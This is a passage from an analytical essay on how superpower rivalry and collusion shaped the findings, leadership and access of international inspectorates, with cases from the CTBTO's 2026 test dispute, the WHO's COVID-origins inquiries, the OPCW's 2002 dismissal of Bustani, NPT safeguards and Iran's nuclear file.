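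The seismology does not justify so confident a reading. The multiplication assumes decoupling, which is part of what the Americans have to prove. An explosion and the collapse of its cavity should also happen in the same place, but the coordinates in Floyd's statement are about 60 kilometres apart. They may be wrong by a wide margin, since NORSAR warned that the location was uncertain. Osugi places the coordinates more than 100 kilometres from the test site, while Yeaw located the explosion at the site. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in commercial satellite images either, though a state that hid the shock would presumably have hidden the preparations too.

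### Why the CTBTO could go no further

If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have demanded an explanation from China through the CTBTO or requested an inspection, in which an international team would have looked for traces of a nuclear explosion near the source of the signal. Governments would still have made the final judgement, because the treaty leaves them, rather than the staff, to decide what an event was. This division of labour helps Floyd's position because the staff can publish coordinates and error margins without having to accuse a nuclear power of cheating.

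Floyd's speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February focused on the gap. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026) asked whether the network could determine the origin of everything it recorded, answered "no", and then listed consultations, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections as the treaty's other tools. Yeaw spoke to the same conference that day. According to the Star Tribune, he called the event a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to its test site as the United States allows near its own in Nevada.

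The complaint has some force, but the United States bears part of the blame. Neither country has ratified the treaty, so neither has to admit inspectors. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). The two countries disagree about what happened in June 2020, yet both have kept in place the rule that stops anyone from checking. The result is close to mutual silence, whether or not they coordinated.

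### The dispute to late 2026

In April, Floyd publicly warned both Washington and Moscow that other countries would follow if either resumed testing, and said that he had met US officials and put his case to the Russian foreign minister (Lederer, 2026, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*). This was a political intervention by the head of a technical body, though well within the treaty's purpose.

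The superpowers increasingly dealt with the allegation themselves. On 1 May the United States, Britain and France proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on detecting tests of any size. In September US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had been quietly discussing the alleged test with China. The following week the US government set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its own detection of decoupled blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

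In October CNN reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNN's source credited China with the idea, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), but senior Chinese officials denied proposing it. Such visits might answer the question that the CTBTO could not, but without international staff or a published report. A third country would have to take the two governments' word, which would be of little use if they had agreed to reassure each other.

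US officials also attacked the treaty. On 8 October the American mission to the UN advertised an event by claiming that the world had been "hoodwinked" by "an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). At the event Yeaw argued that the treaty's checks cannot establish whether states are keeping to a ban on explosions of any size. Floyd had admitted in February that the monitoring network has this limitation, but concluded that states should ratify the treaty to make its inspections available. A day later Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, described the data from the CTBTO and civilian networks as still inconclusive (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

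Floyd kept his post. His second four-year term had started in August 2025, before the dispute, so he did not need anyone's vote during it. In November he told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that he was in Namibia, where about 250 experts, including Russians, from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an on-site inspection of an imaginary nuclear test.

The CTBTO's funding was tighter. In August, according to SWP, the United States had yet to pay its 2026 contribution. The same month the European Union worried about a budget frozen in cash terms and urged late payers, without naming any, to settle their debts (The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026)). The American share was 22 percent in 2016, when members of Congress were already trying to restrict it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.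 Their bills spared the monitoring network, the part of the organization that collects information the United States can use. Because American reluctance to pay goes back so far, the missing contribution is weak evidence that Washington was punishing Floyd.

On the four tests, the CTBTO reported honestly, though incompletely at first, its head kept his job, its funding was strained, and it never had the access it needed. No government is known to have changed its policy because of what Floyd reported, which is unsurprising because the honest answer was that nobody could tell.

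### The origin of COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a harder task because the evidence it wanted was in hospital records, market stalls and laboratories rather than in the ground beneath a neighbouring country. Its members must report serious outbreaks, but the WHO is not an inspectorate, and its staff can enter a country only when the government lets them in.

Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by 2 January 2020, but no sequence became public until 11 January. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings from that month in which WHO officials complained about how little China was telling them. In public, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was praising China's transparency. His defenders argue, perhaps rightly, that praise was the only way to keep information coming. The WHO still fails the honesty test for those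 weeks, because other governments were using his public assessment to decide how worried to be, and his own staff did not share it.

The United States then applied its own pressure. In April 2020 Trump suspended American payments to the WHO and accused it of helping China to cover up the outbreak. In July his administration gave formal notice that the United States would leave. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, in January 2021, while a team of international experts was in quarantine in Wuhan.

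#### The joint study of 2021

In May 2020, the WHO's member states, including China, asked for a search for the animal source of the virus and how it reached people. China accepted the inquiry on terms that gave Chinese scientists most of the fieldwork. The team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members, who were to agree on a joint report. The international members asked for the raw data on 174 early cases but received only summaries.

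The report, published on 30 March 2021, rated four ways the virus could have reached people: spread through an intermediate animal was "likely to very likely", direct spread from the original animal host "possible to likely", frozen food "possible", and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international members, said in a Danish documentary later that year that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

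American pressure did not protect the team from Chinese pressure, even though Washington was pressing just as hard as Beijing and in the opposite direction. The Americans were pressing from outside, in speeches and press releases, while half of the authors answered to the Chinese government and helped draft the text. American hostility probably made matters worse by making any mention of a laboratory look like a concession to Washington. Rivalry can protect a finding only if both rivals, or neither, can influence the people who write it.

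Tedros criticised the report in ways the joint team could not. On the day of publication he told member states that the assessment of a possible laboratory accident had not been extensive enough, that the experts had struggled to get raw data, and that he was ready to send another mission. The United States and 13 other governments issued a statement of concern. Their backing allowed him to contradict a document that carried his own organisation's name, although Washington had treated him as Beijing's mouthpiece a year earlier.

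In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase of its investigation into the origins of COVID-19, which would include audits of laboratories in the Wuhan area. Zeng Yixin, the deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan as disrespectful of common sense and arrogant towards science, and no member state had the power to make China accept it.

#### The report of 2025

The WHO gave the question to a new panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, whose members serve as individuals and come from many countries. China no longer had a half share in the text, but it controlled the evidence as much as before. Some useful data emerged almost by accident in early 2023, when Chinese researchers posted genetic sequences from swabs taken at the Huanan market in Wuhan to an international database. Scientists abroad noticed the sequences, downloaded them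 and asked about them, and the data soon disappeared from the site. Tedros said that China should have shared them three years earlier.

On 27 June 2025 the panel published its assessment that the weight of the available evidence favoured a natural spillover to humans, either directly from bats or through another animal. It found no evidence that anyone had deliberately engineered the virus. It also found none that the virus had been spreading outside China before December 2019, which undercut a theory Chinese officials had promoted.

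The panel reached no verdict on a laboratory accident because it lacked the information to investigate the possibility properly or exclude it. The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and records of work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. China had supplied none of these. American and German intelligence agencies had indicated that they leaned towards a laboratory origin, but had not published their evidence for this view. Tedros concluded that every hypothesis had to remain open.

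The panel based its leaning on the "available evidence", and a government that chooses which records to release also influences which hypothesis those records favour. The direction of the bias is hard to guess here, since China withheld data on the markets as well as on the laboratories, and full market data might have strengthened the case for a natural origin. The panel was right to publish its leaning with a list of what was missing, so that readers could decide how much to discount it. The panel was not unanimous. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked for their names to be removed.

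The panel endorsed neither superpower's position and said publicly which government was withholding the data. The White House had put up a web page two months earlier presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin, and Beijing had just published a policy paper arguing that the search should move to the United States.

The WHO's finances at the time make this more impressive. On returning to office in January 2025, Trump ordered a second withdrawal, and the United States left a year later with about $260 million in unpaid dues. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. In May 2025, during this funding crisis, China pledged an extra $500 million over five years. The report published the next month still stated plainly its central point, that China had not handed over what the WHO had asked for, although we would expect more discretion if money simply bought influence.

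Rivalry explains only part of this. The panel's members did not depend on the WHO for their careers, and Tedros, whom member states had re-elected unopposed in 2022, could not serve a third term. Still, the American departure gave China more influence over the budget without giving it control over the panel's text. The WHO also lost the member with the strongest interest in getting the Chinese records, though years of American pressure had not produced them.

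### How the United States removed José Bustani

In the third case, the inspectorate's head lost his post even though Russia and China both supported him. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague since it opened in 1997. In 2000, a year early, member states unanimously re-elected him for a second term that was to run until May 2005. By early 2002, the United States wanted him removed.

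American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging the organisation's finances, demoralising its staff and pursuing initiatives that members had not approved. The OPCW had cut back its inspections for lack of money, but late payments by members, including the United States, had contributed substantially to the shortage. Bustani said Washington wanted him removed because he had been encouraging Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Membership would have brought his inspectors into Iraq while Washington was building a case for war. The Bush administration denied that this was its motive. No public document settles the point, and both explanations could be true.

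#### Two votes, two counting rules

Washington first tried to get rid of Bustani without a vote. It asked Brazil to recall him, and Brazil declined. John Bolton, then the undersecretary of state for arms control, told Bustani to resign, and he refused. In March 2002 the United States put a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's 41-member executive council. The motion failed with 17 votes in favor, 5 against and 18 abstentions, because decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of all council members, or 28 votes.

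The Americans then called a special session of the full membership, the conference of states parties. On 22 April the conference voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss Bustani. The seven opponents included Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia. The United Kingdom, Japan and other American allies voted with the United States.

Both the amount of lobbying and the way votes were counted changed between March and April. The conference also requires a two-thirds majority, but only of members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. A government that abstained to stay out of the quarrel was in effect supporting Bustani in the council, but its abstention did not count for either side in the conference.

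| | Executive council, March | Conference, April |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of removal | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Two-thirds of | all 41 members | the 55 votes cast |
| Votes needed | 28 | 37 |
| Result | Bustani stays | Bustani goes |

The 48 governments that voted for the motion were about a third of the OPCW's 145 members. To defeat it, at least 25 governments had to vote against, so Bustani needed 18 of the 43 abstainers to oppose the United States. Russia and China could not provide those votes, because they had only one vote each and no veto.

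Money helps explain why so many governments abstained. The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and Charles Hanley of the Associated Press reported in 2005 that its delegation had suggested it would withhold its dues if Bustani stayed. A delegate who thought the dismissal unjust could also reasonably fear that the OPCW would collapse without American money. Many governments may have decided to accept the loss of one man's job to preserve the inspections. That choice was unheroic but not foolish, and any superpower that contributes a large share of an organization's budget can force other governments to make it.

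#### The tribunal

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled in his favour (Judgment No. 2232), finding the accusations against him vague and the procedure unfair. More broadly, it reasoned that a fixed term is meant to protect the head of an organisation from pressure and political change, and that a governing body free to end the term whenever it liked would remove that protection.

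The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had not asked for his job back, and Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, had held it for a year. The OPCW bore the costs, which its members share, so the United States, which had organised the dismissal, paid at most a fraction of a modest bill. In the terms of the model, the ruling added almost nothing to the United States' cost of overruling. It did put on record that the members had acted unlawfully, and the next head to face such a motion could quote it.

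We can learn less about honest reporting from this case than from the other two, because the United States was not trying to change a particular finding. The OPCW went on inspecting, and nobody has shown that its inspectors wrote softer reports after April 2002. The more likely damage is harder to detect, because it lies in every later head of an inspectorate knowing that unanimous re-election, the support of two great powers and a good legal case had not saved the OPCW's director-general from dismissal.

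### The rule and its exception

| Test | CTBTO, 2026 | WHO, 2020 to 2025 | OPCW, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Yes, after an incomplete first statement | No in early 2020, compromised in 2021, yes in 2025 | No finding in dispute |
| Head keeps the post | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access and funding | No inspections; US contribution late | Chinese data withheld; US money gone | Inspections continued |
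| Governments act on the report | No | No | Not tested |

When the superpowers disagree, their opposing pressure protects what an inspectorate says much better than its access or funding. Neither Washington nor Beijing could dictate Floyd's statement of 17 February or the WHO panel's report of 2025, and each had reason to complain if the other tried. But China could withhold its laboratory records and the United States could stop paying without anyone's consent. A rival superpower can protest such decisions but not reverse them. The usual result is a truthful report that lacks central evidence, which is still worth having if the inspectors state what is missing.

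The exception is a decision that one superpower can win by collecting votes. Russia and China opposed Bustani's removal, but the conference's rules let the United States win with the votes of a third of the members while another 43 abstained. If the conference had used the council's rule and required two-thirds of all members, the motion would have needed 97 votes rather than the 48 it received.

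## When two superpowers act together against other countries: nuclear safeguards

Bustani had the support of Russia and China, but a country that faces both superpowers at once has no comparable support. The closest precedent is the Cold War effort by the United States and the Soviet Union to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. They relied mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, while the five states that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs. The IAEA checks that the states without nuclear weapons keep their promise.

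### Why rivals would share the work

Scholars had usually explained the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one of two ways. Some saw a grand bargain, in which most states willingly gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. Others saw a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two accounts in a game-theoretic model. Elisabeth Roehrlich notes, in a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, that the paper uses the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it and acted at other states' expense.

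According to the theory, most states without nuclear weapons would rather see no new state acquire them than see every state do so, and they comply as long as they expect others to. A few want nuclear weapons regardless. If those few succeed, their neighbours have reason to reconsider complying, so somebody has to coerce the hold-outs.

Coercion uses up resources and goodwill, especially with an ally, who may resent it for years. A superpower that acted alone could also give its rival an advantage, as would have happened if Washington had forced its allies to stay non-nuclear while Moscow let a client build a bomb. Each superpower therefore had reason to act only if the other did.

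The theory needs willing states as well as superpower cooperation, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each superpower values a world without new nuclear powers at 12 points, and coercing one hold-out imposes a burden of 4. With five hold-outs, a superpower acting alone would lose 20 points to gain 12, so it would not act. If the two shared the burden equally, each would lose 10 and come out 2 points ahead. With ten hold-outs, each would lose 20 even after sharing, and the arrangement would collapse.

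Coe and Vaynman argued that the superpowers waited until the late 1960s because each had earlier seen advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. In their account, both changed their minds after France and China became nuclear powers and then defied their patrons.

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman documented collusion between the superpowers in negotiating and enforcing the treaty, including shared responses to suspicious activity and a refusal to help states that wanted the bomb. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and the data supported their predictions. They concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. That conclusion follows from the theory, so it is less secure than the evidence of collusion. The data cover how the superpowers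 treated hold-outs, so they cannot show whether inspectors reported honestly about those states.

An internal American history of the negotiations, since released by the State Department, gives a rough count of the hold-outs. It lists nine governments as "Problem Countries": Australia, Brazil, West Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania and Yugoslavia. Several were American allies, and Romania belonged to the Soviet bloc. Six of the nine had ratified the treaty by 1976. Brazil joined in 1998, and India and Israel never joined. The difficult cases were few and most gave way, as the theory requires, but the list cannot show how many did so because of coercion.

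Superpowers can act together in this way without false findings. If they want to catch hold-outs, they need accurate reports about them, so the finding they both prefer may be close to what the evidence supports, in which case the inspectorate has no pressure to resist. The danger comes when they want to accuse a country without proof, protect a friendly country, close a case (as the great powers later wanted to do with Iran) or exempt themselves.

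### The fight over inspecting West Germany

In September 1966 the head of the Soviet delegation to the IAEA told Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that West Germany was Moscow's main concern, according to *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev 1999), a history by one of the Soviet negotiators. *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn 2006), written by a US negotiator, reports that Moscow wanted IAEA inspectors in West German plants but refused to admit them to its own peaceful ones.

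West Germany already had inspectors from Euratom, the nuclear agency it had founded in 1957 with France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The non-nuclear members wanted the IAEA to accept Euratom's checks as equal to its own and not interfere. They feared industrial espionage, and Bunn recalled that West Germany and Italy disliked having Soviet nationals as IAEA inspectors. Both countries also had doubts about permanently giving up the right to nuclear weapons. Timerbaev thought the commercial complaints were mostly a respectable cover for those doubts. He was not a neutral judge, but his account is easier to believe because an American colleague reports the same doubts.

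The United States wanted to satisfy its European allies without endangering the treaty. In its first draft, in August 1965, it asked states only to cooperate in applying IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", wording that allowed for Euratom's inspections. The first Soviet draft had no inspection clause. During the negotiations, American officials came to see the problem with Euratom's claim to inspect its own members. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked how anyone would persuade 120 other countries to accept outside inspectors if the Western Europeans inspected themselves. A White House adviser warned that other blocs would set up a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom".

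By February 1967 West German officials had agreed on their aims, which Timerbaev lists. They wanted to avoid an inspection article if possible. Otherwise, they wanted the same rules for the nuclear powers' civil industry, protection for Euratom, and automatic instruments at a few key points instead of frequent visits. That spring they rejected an American compromise that would have given Euratom three years to reach an arrangement with the IAEA. Washington also said it had stopped a shipment that West German nuclear power plants needed, which angered the Euratom governments.

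The two delegations in Geneva eventually resolved the impasse in informal talks, some held on walks in the mountains. An American official had suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside auditors, who check the books periodically. Roland Timerbaev made this possible with wording that let a state accept IAEA inspection "either individually or together with other states", so that Euratom could negotiate as a group without the treaty naming it.

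Neither delegation had permission to agree to this, so, according to Bunn, the Americans reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. The head of the American delegation privately told Rusk what had happened. The episode fits the idea of disguised collusion, except that the negotiators also hid it from parts of their own governments.

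In September 1967 the Euratom Commission noted in a memo that the American and Soviet positions were gradually converging (European Commission, 1967). The following month the American ambassador told one of its commissioners that Washington accepted the Soviet draft because Euratom's members could negotiate collectively under it, according to the archive's summary of Schaetzel (1967), *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. West Germany kept objecting, and in December President Lyndon Johnson sent Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger a confidential message urging him to accept. On 18 January 1968 the superpowers presented the agreed article, and its text did not change again.

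### What the allies won

The non-nuclear Euratom states lost the argument over whether the IAEA would inspect them, but they influenced the inspection rules. They delayed ratifying the treaty until the IAEA's members had worked out rules that the Euratom states could accept. According to Bunn, this gave them enough bargaining leverage to protect Euratom's position. Although the superpowers could write the treaty, it would not work in Western Europe unless West Germany signed and ratified it.

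The result was the model agreement of 1971, which became the standard for inspections under the treaty. Inspectors on routine visits may go only to agreed "strategic points" where nuclear material passes or sits. A state can refuse to accept a particular inspector, and the IAEA must protect commercial secrets and use the state's own accounting. A state may also withdraw nuclear material from inspection while using it for a non-explosive military purpose, such as fuelling a submarine.

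The agreement also caps the amount of routine inspection. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the number of kilograms the plant holds or the number it processes in a year, whichever is larger. The maximum cannot fall below 450 person-days. A plant with 400 kilograms can receive up to 600 person-days of inspection. If it grows to 1,600 kilograms, the limit only doubles, to 1,200 person-days, so the maximum inspection time per kilogram falls by half.

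| Party | Aim on inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | IAEA inspectors in West Germany, none at home | Achieved both, though inspections in Euratom states began in practice only in 1978 |
| United States | A clause that Moscow and the NATO allies could both accept | Achieved, after long delays |
| West Germany and Italy | No IAEA inspectors, or equal treatment with the nuclear powers | IAEA inspectors, but with limited access and a large role for Euratom |

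These limits later helped Iraq, a country few of the negotiators had in mind. Iraq had also accepted the standard agreement, and in the 1980s it ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors checked the material that Iraq had declared. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but the routine system gave them little reason or opportunity to look into other buildings. The IAEA's board approved stronger measures only in 1997. Joint pressure had brought inspection to states that did not want it, but the limits accepted in return for their consent left the inspectorate much better at checking whether declarations were correct than whether they were complete.

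### A suspected test site in South Africa

In early August 1977, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa. He asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear power from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Moscow also warned Britain, France and West Germany. Carter replied privately on 15 August that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet reports, according to an August 1977 newspaper article, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*.

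American officials were less certain in private. Philip Farley of the State Department wrote in a memo of 13 August 1977, *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility in the Kalahari Desert, but that the evidence was not conclusive and little more was likely to arrive soon. He still recommended acting at once, because waiting might increase the risk of an explosion.

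Farley proposed that the United States and France, South Africa's main nuclear suppliers, ask to inspect the site. If South Africa refused, Washington would end all nuclear cooperation. Farley considered inviting IAEA observers but acknowledged that the agency might find this "politically infeasible". The agency's board had removed South Africa from its seat two months earlier. A draft letter to the French foreign minister, attached to the memo, explained that an outsider such as Canada or the IAEA would be useful because it had no commercial interest that would make the inspectors' findings suspect. This reasoning is consistent with Keohane and Martin's argument, since Washington wanted to rely on a reputation for impartiality that it lacked itself.

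The superpowers continued to compete while they cooperated. After its private warning, Moscow had its news agency TASS accuse the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa develop nuclear weapons. Washington nevertheless told the Soviets that it fully shared their concern, according to the State Department cable *South African Nuclear Issue* (22 August 1977). The cable lists three assurances that the United States had demanded: that South Africa neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that no nuclear explosive test of any kind would take place in the country.

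South Africa gave the assurances. In a cable on 26 August, the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) denied that the site was for testing and promised "there will not be any nuclear explosive testing of any kind in South Africa". No international team inspected the site. About eight months later an American intelligence memorandum, *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, stated that analysts were "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to".

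Joint pressure prevented the test but did not end South Africa's weapons programme, which went on to build six nuclear bombs. South Africa later dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted IAEA inspectors. The superpowers' suspicion was correct, but their evidence in August 1977 did not prove it. An honest inspectorate asked for a finding that month could have said only that it needed to visit the site.

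The two governments did not need such a finding because they already agreed and wanted results quickly. Farley thought it could even be acceptable for South Africa to dismantle the site without admitting its purpose, provided that it also renounced testing, opened all its nuclear plants to inspection and joined the treaty. That might have been a good deal for everyone worried about a bomb, but it would have left other countries with no independent account of what had happened.

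### Did joint backing bend the IAEA?

There is no known Cold War case in which the two superpowers jointly forced the IAEA to change a finding on a third country. This is weak evidence of the agency's independence, for the same reasons that apply to the IMF's staff. Inspectors looked mainly at declared material, so they seldom found anything a superpower would want changed, and in the South African case neither superpower asked for their opinion.

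The agency's head took part in the politics of the treaty. In September 1967 the Soviet representative asked Sigvard Eklund, the Swedish director-general, about a resolution declaring the IAEA ready to inspect under the treaty, and Eklund responded favourably. Twelve days later he told the agency's annual conference that its existing system could handle the work. Timerbaev records that the United States had earlier asked the Soviet Union to put off any open examination of the system's effectiveness because the negotiations were attracting worldwide attention.

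Eklund's assurance suited both superpowers and stood to give his agency a much larger job, but it may also have been sincere. The immediate question was whether the IAEA could account for nuclear material in West German power plants, and it was reasonable to expect that it could. Iraq's hidden programme later exposed a weakness that Eklund had not addressed, but nothing shows that he or his staff thought the system inadequate in 1967.

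Joint backing gave the agency access it would otherwise have struggled to get. Before the treaty, its inspectors checked only the particular reactors or materials that governments had agreed to submit. Afterwards, every treaty member without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. The Soviet Union refused to let Euratom inspect itself, and the United States pressured its allies into agreeing. Without pressure from both, the treaty might have had no compulsory inspection. Ten years before his South African memo, Farley was one of two State Department officials who recommended dropping the inspection requirement because it could harm relations with West Germany.

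The two superpowers supported rules and access more readily than individual findings. The first state that the IAEA's board reported to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards commitments was Iraq in 1991, when the Cold War was over. A superpower that supports inspection in general may still want to decide for itself what happens in a particular case.

### The states that nobody had to inspect

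The treaty's inspection article applies only to states without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came close to making its own exemption a condition. In December 1966 Seaborg told Rusk that Moscow would probably accept compulsory inspection if the treaty did not require inspections on Soviet soil or give Euratom equal status. When Rusk suggested in June 1967 that both superpowers might open their civilian reactors to the IAEA, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko replied that the matter was irrelevant to the treaty.

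Other governments objected. India, Brazil, Sweden, Switzerland, Nigeria and Ethiopia wanted the same inspections for every country, according to Timerbaev. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium complained that inspection would put their industries at a disadvantage. To answer them, Johnson announced on 2 December 1967 that the United States would let the IAEA inspect all US nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer three days later, but the Soviet Union did not.

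These offers took a long time to carry out. Britain's agreement with the IAEA dates from 1978, the American one from 1980, the French from 1981, the Soviet from 1985 and the Chinese from 1989. Moscow offered only selected plants, saying that its civilian and military work were hard to separate. The IAEA inspected very few sites in any of the five countries because it could not afford more. The offers did remove some of the other states' grounds for complaint, as intended.

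The exemption turns the superpowers' silence about each other into a legal rule. Ruling out unwelcome findings in advance by treaty is easier for them than trading votes to cancel those findings later. Inspectors have nothing to suppress, the head of the inspectorate has no reason to risk the post, and an observer counting distorted reports would find none. The inspectorate looks honest on every test because it has never had to make a finding that the superpowers would oppose.

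A reasonable argument for the rule is that inspections exist to detect the diversion of civilian material to weapons, and a state that may legally make weapons has less reason to divert it secretly. But the nuclear powers also made promises, including promises not to transfer nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament, and the treaty gives no inspectorate the job of checking whether they keep them. It left out these checks partly because, as Bunn notes, negotiators thought a secret transfer of bomb designs or material would be very hard to detect.

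The superpowers also accommodated each other on the treaty's articles about weapons. Alberque (2017) shows that they worked closely together to make these articles compatible with NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, under which American weapons are kept in allied countries. Decades later, Russia accused the United States and its allies of breaking the treaty through those arrangements. Such an understanding lasts only as long as both sides find it useful, and an inspectorate without the right to examine the matter cannot settle the dispute when it returns.

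A similar exemption would do more damage in an AI agreement. The published draft of a US-Chinese AI agreement borrows from the nuclear treaty, but that treaty mainly restrains countries that lack nuclear weapons. An agreement to limit the most advanced AI would have to restrain the United States and China, the two countries that are ahead, and the exemption would cover both of them.

### Germany, parity and the way out for hold-outs

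The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, doubts that French and Chinese defiance brought the superpowers together and gives more weight to strategic parity. Once Soviet missiles could devastate the United States, both governments needed to stabilise Europe, which meant keeping nuclear weapons from a divided Germany. On his account, the campaign against new nuclear powers was partly a result of the rapprochement rather than its cause.

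Timerbaev's history supports Nuti on the Soviet side, as West Germany dominated the internal Soviet discussion. Nuti also cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that a bomb in India or Pakistan "would not cause any serious international tension". When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had already signed the treaty, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

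The United States made similar compromises. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it needed Pakistan's help more than it needed to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme. Hal Brands, in the same forum, quotes Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying that the United States still objected to the programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti concludes that both superpowers could oppose the spread of nuclear weapons only when they had nothing more urgent to deal with.

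If he is right, joint pressure depends on the superpowers sharing a fear and having no better use for the third country. An inspectorate could therefore receive strong backing against one state and be ignored when it reported the same conduct by another. Coe and Vaynman's theory is consistent with this, but its division of the world into compliers and hold-outs gives little idea of which hold-outs a superpower will protect.

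Rivalry between the superpowers may have left other countries room to escape their pressure. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of how the United States secured the permanent extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, argues that a sole superpower has a strong motive to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because every new nuclear state limits what it can do. Two rival superpowers have that motive too, but each can also gain by helping the other's enemies or by keeping a useful ally.

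The history of nuclear exports fits this argument. The treaty required inspection of whatever a supplier sold to a non-nuclear state, but it did not require a buyer outside the treaty to open all its other plants. India, Pakistan and Israel could therefore import nuclear goods while keeping some facilities closed to inspectors. Timerbaev reports that the main suppliers did not agree until 1992 and 1993 to make buyers accept inspection of all their plants. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and China was still outside the arrangement.

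Julia Macdonald asked in 2017 whether China would share the Soviet interest in colluding with the United States, and noted that Coe and Vaynman had left the question open. The number of hold-outs may also rise. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute warned that an arms race among the United States, Russia and China would give many states that had renounced nuclear weapons a reason to reconsider. In the earlier example, two superpowers could coerce five countries but not ten. In the case of AI, a hold-out that lost access to American chips might turn to Chinese ones, and Beijing would lose a customer and perhaps an ally by refusing to sell them.

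## When the great powers jointly want a case closed: Iran's nuclear file

During the Cold War the two superpowers seldom needed a particular verdict from the IAEA, but in 2015 six governments needed it to close a case. The United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany had negotiated a deal in which Iran would limit its nuclear programme and they would lift sanctions. Iran refused to carry out its side while the agency was still investigating whether the country had once tried to build a bomb. Iran therefore stood to gain from the joint pressure on the agency and had no wish to complain about interference.

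### An inquiry that had stalled

The case began in 2002, when evidence of undeclared Iranian nuclear sites became public. According to Rauf's *Resolving concerns about Iran's nuclear programme*, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and had adopted 12 resolutions on the matter by September 2012. In November 2011 Yukiya Amano, who then led the agency, listed 12 areas of concern, ranging from detonators to fitting a new payload into a missile. Much of the evidence came from member states. The agency judged it "overall, credible" because different sources agreed on the people, the dates and the technical details.

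Ten rounds of talks with Iran in 2012 and 2013 made no progress. The two sides then agreed on 18 practical steps, but only three concerned possible weapons work. Iran had completed just one of those three by July 2015.

### A date for the last report

On 14 July 2015, the day the six powers concluded their deal, Amano and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation signed a "road-map" for finishing the inquiry. Iran would send explanations by 15 August and the agency would reply with questions by 15 September. All meetings and visits would end by 15 October, and Amano would give the board a final assessment by 15 December.

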